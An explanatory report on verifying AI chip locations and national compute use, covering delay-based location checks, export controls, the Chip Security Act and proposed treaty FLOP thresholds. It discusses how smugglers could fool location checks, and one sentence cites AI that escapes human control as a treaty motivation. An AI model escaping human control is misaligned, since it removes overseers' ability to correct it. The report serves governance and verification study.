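# Verifying where each AI chip is and verifying how much compute a country has used

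## What export checks and AI treaties each need to know

Compute verification means checking claims about where the processors that companies and states use for artificial intelligence are, how many there are, and how much work they have done. The verifier could be a government agency, an international inspectorate or a rival state's technical team. US export controls already bar certain chips from certain countries, so a verifier has to establish whether a given chip is in a permitted country now. A treaty limiting AI could cap how much computing capacity a facility or a country holds, or how much computing it performs. The verifier would then have to establish how much capacity exists today or how much computing has been done since the last report.

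A verifier can't work out how much compute a country has used, the figure a treaty needs, just by locating every known chip and adding them up. The total would leave out chips that were never on the list, and a chip's location doesn't show whether it was running or switched off during the month.

### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train or run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by passing large amounts of data through it. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip, though Nvidia has since released faster ones.

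Training and inference both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. This work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs these operations. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate of one H100 at a stated number format, so a chip with two and a half times that peak counts as 2.5. The format matters because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers.

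Governments try to control AI through chips because the other ingredients are harder to control. A developer can copy code and data in minutes and carry them across a border on a drive, but can't do the same with the hardware for a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the supply chain to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, three producers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory, while ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. A government with influence over these firms can track chips from the time they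 are made.

Compute could become a less effective means of controlling AI because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the amount needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time. More actors could then develop that capability, and in smaller buildings. Counting compute also cannot establish how dangerous a model is. Baker and colleagues concede that even if a verifier proved that a developer had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the limit reduces the risk.

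### Why export controls exist, and where treaty proposals stand

The US justifies its export controls on military grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict goods that could "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). For AI chips, that country is chiefly China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), successive administrations have wanted to preserve the American lead in advanced chips, slow China's development of military and intelligence capabilities, and stop Chinese civilian technology from strengthening its armed forces. The US has had specific controls on advanced computing chips since October 2022.

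In 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). It kept that presumption for more powerful chips.

A licence controls the sale of a chip but does not keep the chip in place afterwards. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the policy researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual smuggling route: a shell company or distributor imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them, and they go on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

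To curb this traffic, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors and tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Eastland also reported, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Nvidia would now require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track them. Nvidia's industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The method that Transformer described times a signal between the chip and a server at a known place.

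The case for an AI treaty starts from dangers that states share. Baker and colleagues give the examples of AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build and AI that escapes human control. A state that restrains itself alone may fall behind, so rivals would want proof of each other's restraint. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that set out verification or enforcement measures in substantial detail. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on compute use. Chip location therefore matters for treaties too, as one part of what they would need to verify.

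Some newer proposals would move most of the verification to the chip factory. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of frontier models for about ten years. During the pause, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips fit only for inference, two of the co-authors told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

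No treaty limiting AI compute is in force. The closest diplomatic development is the September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI and have a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says these measures have no enforcement or verification mechanism and do not amount to arms control. President Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Any account of treaty checks therefore relies on proposals, arithmetic, and experience with nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

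### Chips held and computing done

Compute can be measured as a stock, the number of chips or H100-equivalents a country holds at one moment, or as a flow, the number of FLOP those chips perform over a period. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre on 31 March learns how many are there, but not how much computation they did that month.

A hypothetical country might have five million H100-class chips, with 100,000 in each of fifty facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so this country would have about a quarter of them. In a 30-day month, or about 2.6 million seconds, one H100 running at its peak could perform 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, one facility 2.6 × 10^26, and the whole country 1.3 × 10^28.

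Real chips perform well below their peak because they spend time waiting for data, other chips or customers. Suppose two neighbouring facilities each hold 100,000 chips, and over a month one runs at 40 per cent of its capacity and the other at 10 per cent. The busier one performs about 10^26 FLOP, and the other performs a quarter of that. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, controlled the export of a closed model's weights if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who counted chips at the end of the month would find the same number in both facilities and could not tell from the count which had done more computation.

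Conversely, if the country bought another million chips and left them in their crates, it would break a cap on chips held without using any more compute. A treaty's drafters therefore have to decide whether to cap chips held or compute used, and at what level, before anyone can design the inspections.

To verify a national total, the verifier must also look for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of undeclared use into two parts. The verifier must account for the use of known data centres, and must also gain confidence that no one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An export check involves no such search because it covers only chips that have already been identified. All five million chips on the invented country's list could pass a location check while another 200,000 sat in a warehouse outside the capital. However, moving a listed chip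 from one declared facility to another would not change the national total.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A check can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm when everyone has kept the rule, perhaps because network congestion delayed a chip's reply. With a given test, the verifier can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, a verifier who sets a stricter cut-off will catch more smuggled chips but also accuse more honest owners.

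Verifiers measure their ability to catch cheating by detection probability, the chance that a violation of a given size raises at least one alarm. The figure means little without the size. If a test catches a diverted chip half the time, one diverted chip has an even chance of getting through, but ten diverted chips, all tested, would all get through only about once in a thousand attempts. This assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A smuggler who has learned to fool the test will fool it all ten times, so the detection probability falls towards the chance of spotting the trick.

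False alarms grow with the number of checks. If one check in a thousand on an honest chip gives a false alarm, an exporter with a shipment of 2,000 chips can expect two, and an official can investigate both. Checking every chip in the invented country once would give 5,000 false alarms, or 100 for every facility, which is too many to treat each as a diplomatic incident. Verifying a national total wouldn't require that, since even if all 5,000 chips were missing, they would make up 0.1 per cent of the stock. An export official can't ignore individual chips in this way, because each chip in a prohibited country is a violation.

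| | Export check | Treaty check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit checked | One identified chip | A facility or a whole country |
| Time covered | The moment of the check | The date of a declaration, or the period since the last report |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no: the chip is in a permitted country | A quantity with a margin of error: H100-equivalents held or FLOP performed |
| What follows from an alarm | The chipmaker notifies the government, which looks for the chip and its buyer | The verifier asks the state to explain the discrepancy and may then inspect |

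The treaty entry in the last row depends on how a treaty is designed, because none exists. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site they suspect. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a state's refusal to admit inspectors as presumptive evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Export rules that count compute

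The table shows the typical case, but US export policy has repeatedly included requirements of the kind listed in the treaty column. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 and never enforced, gave most countries a cumulative allocation of computing power for each company. Under the licensing policy of January 2026, an exporter must certify that its shipments of a given chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

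Export checks came closest to needing the same information as an AI treaty in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for advanced chips going to certain data centres. The rule covers any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. This unit combines a chip's peak rate with the length of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, and can cover chips already installed. A chip can therefore stay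 where its maker legally shipped it and pass every location check, yet become part of a violation when the operator rents it to a new customer.

Here the government regulates a quantity but relies largely on paperwork to learn what it is. Exporters need a licence if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use, and the bureau expects them to keep records of how the data centre vets its customers. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve that before shipping. This may work tolerably well with companies that want to keep buying American chips. Baker and colleagues set a harder test for a treaty. Verification has to work even against a state that is determined to hide what it is doing, and that state would be keeping the records.

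## What a location check establishes about one chip

A government can check where a chip is without relying on the owner's records by sending the chip a message and timing the answer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this delay-based check as the most promising way to locate AI chips. For example, a cloud company may have declared an H100 at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore, and the government wants to know that nobody has shipped it on to China.

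### Timing a reply

The maker first gives each chip a secret key and records the matching public key with the chip's serial number. To run the check, a server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, producing a reply that nobody could compute without that key. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key. The owner can't record a reply in advance because the number is new each time, and another computer closer to the server can't answer in the chip's place because the reply requires the key.

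The signal had to reach the chip and come back within the measured time, which puts a cap on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 6-millisecond reply doesn't establish that the chip is in the declared building, since it could equally be in Kuala Lumpur or in Singapore itself, but it is enough for an agency that only wants to rule out China. IAPS separates this narrower task from the general problem of locating a chip anywhere, and thinks the narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

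An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't be made to travel faster. Even without deliberate delay, the chip looks farther away than it is, because cables bend, routers queue traffic and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the cap on its distance. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method and the circumstances. Adding servers narrows the chip's possible location, since it must lie inside every server's circle.

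A verifier needs to calculate the maximum distance from the fastest speed at which a signal could physically travel. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than light in fibre, so assuming typical speeds would give tighter circles. But IAPS warns that a smuggler could defeat this with dark fibre, meaning cable that carries no other traffic, because replies would come back sooner than the verifier expects. The most cautious choice is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, in case part of the route is a radio link. At that speed, the 6-millisecond reply puts the chip within 900 km of Singapore, which still excludes China.

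The check locates the chip's secret key, so it locates the chip only if the key can't be extracted from it. A smuggler who extracted the key could load it onto a computer in Singapore that answers on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

### Satellites, inspectors and paperwork

GPS would be far more precise, to about 3 metres in good conditions. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, and IAPS notes that someone can forge the satellite signal with about $200 of equipment. The signal may also fail to reach a chip inside a data centre.

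An inspector can find the chip in its rack and read the serial number, which neither method can do. If the label is genuine, this shows which building the chip is in. But an inspection requires travel, time and permission to enter, and the owner can move the chip the next day. A delay-based check can run every hour, and IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

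Company declarations are the cheapest source and can cover every chip. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But declarations depend on the honesty of whoever makes them, and both sellers and buyers have an interest in the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. That count had not settled the matter for American and Singaporean authorities, who had by then been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which Megaspeed denies.

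### Four possible outcomes

An agency checking a chip's location has to deal with four possible outcomes, and only one of them is evidence against the owner's declaration.

| Outcome | Example for the chip declared in Johor | What follows about its location | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Singapore server gets a valid reply in 6 milliseconds | Within 600 km of Singapore, so outside China | Record the result and check again later |
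| Inconclusive | Singapore server gets a valid reply in 30 milliseconds | Within 3,000 km, which takes in both Johor and Shenzhen | Try other servers and quieter hours, then ask the owner |
| Contradicted | Taipei server gets a valid reply in 3 milliseconds | Within 300 km of Taipei, so not in Johor | Ask for an explanation, compare the licence, send an inspector |
| No reply | No server gets a valid answer | Nothing | Find out whether the chip is off, disconnected or gone |

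The last column gives a plausible procedure, not an official one. The Senate text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let the Commerce Department verify a chip's location in whatever manner it considers appropriate.

A slow reply never contradicts the declaration that a chip is in Johor, because a chip there can also reply slowly. Only a fast reply to a server somewhere else can contradict it. A 3-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would place the chip within about 300 km, but that circle covers both Taiwan and a stretch of the Chinese coast, and the owner may have moved the chip to Taiwan without reporting it. A competent smuggler would delay the reply or disconnect the chip, so the best-hidden chips will tend to produce inconclusive results or no reply.

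Chips can fail to reply to a location check for ordinary reasons, so a missing reply is not in itself evidence of diversion. Owners switch chips off for repairs and keep spares in crates, some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and one firewall change can cut off a whole hall overnight. Missing replies would point to diversion only if diverted chips stopped replying more often than other chips, and an agency can't measure that until it has followed up enough unresponsive chips to see where they were. Patterns are more useful. If 400 chips from one shipment stop replying a week after delivery while everything else in the building replies normally, somebody should inspect the site. IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting among those worth investigating, along with chips that report impossible positions, such as the middle of the Pacific.

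An agency also can't ignore a chip that fails to reply, because owners could then evade the check by unplugging the network cable. A sensible rule is to give the owner a deadline to reconnect the chip or show it to an inspector. If the owner refuses, the agency has stronger grounds for action than the missing reply alone.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose an agency checks a million exported chips, of which 3 per cent have gone to a prohibited country. The agency flags a chip if its reply contradicts the declared location, or if the chip still hasn't confirmed its location after several attempts and a request to the owner. Suppose this flags 90 per cent of diverted chips and 1 per cent of compliant ones. All these figures are assumptions, even the 3 per cent, since nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved.

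The agency flags 27,000 of the 30,000 diverted chips and 9,700 (1 per cent) of the 970,000 compliant chips. About 74 per cent of the 36,700 flagged chips are therefore diverted.

Now suppose that only 0.1 per cent of the chips have been diverted, and leave the check exactly as it was. It flags 900 of the 1,000 diverted chips and 9,990 of the 999,000 compliant ones. Only about 8 per cent of the alarms are true. The check is no worse than before at telling the two kinds of chip apart, but there are far fewer diverted chips to find and slightly more honest ones to accuse. In general, if a share *p* of chips has been diverted, and the check flags a share *d* of diverted chips and a share *f* of compliant ones, then

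share of alarms that are true = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Whether 8 per cent is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. If it opens an inquiry, the typical honest owner has to answer an email, send a photograph of a serial number or let an inspector in. That is a nuisance, but it lets the agency search fewer than 11,000 chips, one in twelve of them diverted, instead of a million, with one in a thousand diverted. If the alarm automatically disabled the chip, eleven of every twelve chips it shut down would belong to people who had kept the rules. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location a regulator can't verify. With so many false alarms, a regulator would need much better evidence before using it.

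A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If the agency repeats the test on the flagged chips and the errors are independent, 810 of the 900 diverted chips fail again but only about 100 of the 9,990 compliant ones do, so 89 per cent of the remaining alarms are true. However, 190 diverted chips now escape detection instead of 100. Independence is also a strong assumption, because a compliant chip that failed due to its data centre's slow or roundabout connection will probably fail again. The second check should therefore be of a different kind, such as a visit.

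The workload is lighter when false alarms share a cause, because they can be cleared together. If each data centre holds 1,000 chips and a bad connection affects all of them at once, 9,990 false alarms come from about ten buildings, and ten conversations might clear them up. Without such grouping, an agency could struggle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House version of the bill would add work for ten full-time staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security and cost $12 million over 2026–2031. If those ten did nothing but follow up the 36,700 alarms in the first example, each would have about fifteen every working day for a year, but the budget office expects them to be busy with regulations, licences and reports to Congress.

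### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Accounts of the bill's requirements differ partly because it has several versions. The Senate text of May 2025 is the strictest about method. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips to have a location verification mechanism before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

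The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own, broader version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). According to the Congressional Budget Office, the mechanisms under that version could include on-site audits and legal attestations as well as location trackers. A revised text that the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June allows a year instead of 180 days. It calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" without specifying a technique.

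The separate bills then mattered less, because the measure was included in the annual defence package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the package already contained it. The last senator whose approval the negotiators needed gave it on 3 December, and Eastland reported that the bill had changed minimally. She wrote that the Commerce Department would have to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill was still not law, but if its final text keeps that "or", a company might be able to comply by auditing its stock, without timing any signals. Much would depend on the rules the department wrote.

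### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia acted before Congress did. On 30 November it told some overseas cloud companies to adopt the tracking software Fleet Intelligence, which they would use to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and said the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is the number in one facility in the invented country, or about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips on Epoch AI's estimate.

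Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program on its servers, which sends readings from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate location from these readings and from network delays, so the method is at least related to the delay-based check. It is hard to judge how closely the two are related. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how an audit will verify location. The software supports three generations of chip. The two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that they are genuine, but the oldest, Hopper, which includes the H100, cannot. Without such a proof, the auditor has to trust that the readings come from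 the chip in question.

The program can't disable a chip, and installing it was originally optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. The November requirement partly answers this objection for the providers it covers. It does less about a shell company that buys chips to relabel them and doesn't intend to run a data centre. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

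### Chips in the right place with the wrong customer

Suppose the H100 in Johor replies promptly to every check for a year. Each reply shows that the chip had power at that moment. Computing a signature takes almost no work, so the replies don't show whether the chip spent the rest of the day training a model or sitting idle. They also don't show what program was running or who was giving the instructions. A customer in Shanghai can rent a chip in Johor and use it over the internet without importing anything.

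Fleet Intelligence records how heavily each chip is working, but it measures that separately from location. The 2025 Senate bill's drafters evidently saw that a location check doesn't cover workload, because the bill would require the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" within a year of enactment.

For a long time, US export law mostly did not restrict remote use of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the remote-access rule that the bureau released on 16 November as a significant departure from that advice. The law firm also questions how far the bureau's existing powers extend, since the bureau itself had pushed for a new statute on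 remote access. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule and supports legislation that would explicitly authorize it.

Suppose the Johor data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, below the rule's limit of about 750. If the customer asks for 200 more in March, bringing the total to 800, the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Operators that were already over the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to obtain one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

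Whether a licence is needed may also depend on whom the customer is working for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from China and the other restricted countries. A Singaporean firm that rents 800 chips in Johor could fall under it if it is training a model for a client in Beijing. What the chips run can matter too, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Renting the 800 chips to a Chinese company might therefore require a licence if the company uses them to train a chatbot, but not if it uses them to recommend products to shoppers.

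## Choosing the treaty quantity and the smallest violation to be caught

Under the remote-access rule, an operator's duties depend on how many chips a customer rents and what the customer runs on them, and a location check can't establish either. Treaty drafters would face the same difficulty on a national scale. They would have to choose which quantity to limit, the level of the limit, and the smallest violation to be caught, meaning the least undeclared compute that the verification system must be able to detect. How accurately inspectors need to count depends on these choices.

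### Four quantities a treaty could limit

A treaty could limit the number of chips a country holds, the capacity of each facility, the FLOP used in one training run, or the total FLOP the country uses in a period. The levels in the table are invented.

| Quantity limited | Example of a rule | What the verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | No more than five million H100-equivalents in the country | Presence: which chips exist, declared or not, and of what type |
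| Capacity per facility | No more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site | Presence and capacity at each site, and whether sites work together |
| FLOP in one training run | No run above 10^25 FLOP | Use: how much computation went into one model |
| Total FLOP used in a period | No more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP a month | Use: how much computation all the chips performed |

A cap on chips held is the easiest to check, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The draft counts even broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. Governments could also cap chip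 production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests quotas like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for controlled drugs.

President Biden's former executive order on AI is a precedent for rules on capacity per facility. It imposed reporting duties on single data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains. That is the capacity of 100,000 H100s, or of one facility in the invented country. Such a rule is weak if it treats each site separately, since developers are learning to train one model across several sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second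 in total, or if they work together on the same task. Even this definition may not be adequate for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable results.

A limit on a single training run is closest to most drafters' concern, but it is harder to verify. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, two facilities could each put 6 × 10^24 FLOP into the same model, breaking the limit even though neither facility passed it alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose to locate the chips, set aside facilities that couldn't support a large run, and check the rest by "compute accounting". Each data centre records what its chips did, lets a verifier test the records, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained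 for a violation. Drafters also have to define a FLOP carefully. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so that a developer couldn't lower the count by using lower-precision numbers.

With a limit on a country's total FLOP, the verifier doesn't have to work out which computation belongs to which model, but does have to know how much computation every chip did, including the millions used only to answer customers' questions. The thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from existing proposals include no such limit. The offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe could impose one indirectly. Each chip would receive a budget of FLOP and stop or slow down sharply when it ran out, until an outside authority renewed its licence. The sum of the budgets issued for a month would cap the month's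 total, if every chip had the mechanism and nobody had tampered with it. Chipmakers could add a software version fairly quickly, but it would be vulnerable to well-resourced opponents.

### The limits that existing proposals name

In their July 2026 comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found that four name thresholds and the other four describe verification methods without setting one. The strict limits they list for a training run go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Some entries in the comparison need qualifying when checked against the proposals themselves.

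Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. They chose a cautious limit because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. The 10^24 limit is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. By then, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and a treaty can't recall them, so the draft sets a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

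Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of the ceilings found in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing such a ceiling would trigger "higher scrutiny". They also propose halting training above some threshold, but don't commit to a figure. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore overstate the proposal when they list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit in it.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is at the top of the range, with a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP and a reporting level of 10^25. The limit covers all the compute that goes into a model's output, including both training and running the model. Aguirre adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation behind those outputs. Biden's order uses the same number, but a verifier couldn't check Aguirre's rate limit by adding up the chips in a building, because a building of that size might be running hundreds of small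 models. Koopmanschap and Barten also give 10^27 FLOP for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, along with a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The threshold follows from the FLOP limits. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak rate would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring should begin, and two years to perform 10^24, the prohibited level. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the first level but would find it impractical to reach the second, so the limit on cluster size partly substitutes for a limit on use.

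### Treaties about single chips, export rules about totals

This draft treaty also blurs the contrast between export checks on single chips and treaty checks on quantities. Within 120 days, each country would have to gather its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing every chip's location, type and, where available, serial number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Most chips could keep running under supervision. But if inspectors could not be sufficiently sure that certain chips weren't doing prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

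To verify that a hall of chips is switched off, a verifier needs to check only whether each chip is there and whether it is off. The verifier doesn't need to know the chip's utilisation or peak rate. This is like an export check repeated 100,000 times, and records of each chip's location would provide much of the evidence. The verifier would need more than those records, though, because a country could switch off every registered chip and still train a model on chips it never registered.

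Some export rules instead limit totals. The AI Diffusion Rule set cumulative allocations, the January 2026 policy caps shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half of American sales, and the remote-access rule counts the capacity a data centre provides to restricted customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and give each foreign buyer a quota of chips.

A cap on shipments is easier to check than a cap on holdings. Suppose an exporter may ship China at most half as many chips of one type as it ships to American customers, and it has shipped 200,000 to China and 400,000 to American customers. An auditor can confirm both figures from the exporter's sales records. If smugglers then bring another 10,000 chips into China through Malaysia, China's stock grows but the exporter's ratio doesn't change. Under a treaty that capped China's stock, the verifier would have to find the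 smuggled chips. Whether a verifier needs facts about single chips or about totals therefore depends on how the rule is worded, not on whether it is an export control or a treaty.

### The nuclear significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. Inspectors can then design their measurements so that the loss of 8 kg would probably raise an alarm, and accept that they may not notice the loss of a few grams. Because the figure is the same at every plant, larger plants need much better measurements. Eight kilograms is 8 per cent of the throughput of a plant that handles 100 kg a year, but only 0.1 per cent at one that handles 8 tonnes a year.

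A compute treaty could use the same method and define its smallest violation as an amount of computation, such as 10^25 undeclared FLOP. The comparison helps in planning inspections, but it fails in several ways that affect what that amount should be.

The 8 kg figure rests on the physics of weapons, which doesn't change, but the computation needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold saving on its own. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that produces such savings. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the threshold whenever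 a model matched earlier performance with less compute. If neither measure kept up, the threshold would be too high, and inspectors would be looking for too large a violation.

Plutonium is also a stock, whereas the amount of computation depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. A thief with 4 kg of plutonium still has 4 kg after a year. Someone with half the chips needed for a month-long run can finish it in two months and then start another on the same chips.

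Finally, diverting plutonium usually requires moving it from where inspectors measure it, so a careful inventory will show if eight kilograms are missing. But an operator can run a prohibited program on a chip in its declared rack, and even 10^25 FLOP of prohibited training can leave the chip inventory unchanged.

### How many chips one violation takes

An amount in FLOP is of little use to an inspector who is counting chips. To convert it, divide the limit by the computation that one chip performs in the time available:

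chips needed = FLOP limit ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40 per cent performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP each second, or about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 9,600 of these chips for 30 days, or about 790 for a year. The last column of the table compares the 30-day figure with the invented country's five million chips.

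| FLOP limit | Chips needed for 30 days | Chips needed for a year | 30-day figure as a share of five million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 960 | 79 | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 790 | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 7,900 | 2% |
| 10^27 | 960,000 | 79,000 | 19% |

The choice among the published limits determines what inspectors would look for. At 10^27 FLOP, a month-long violation would use almost ten of the country's fifty facilities. At 10^24 FLOP, it would use less than 1 per cent of one facility, or 60 of the 16-chip sets that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, if somebody managed to make them work together. The draft forbids owners to link such sets or to use them for prohibited training, but inspectors would still need a way to find out if an owner had done so.

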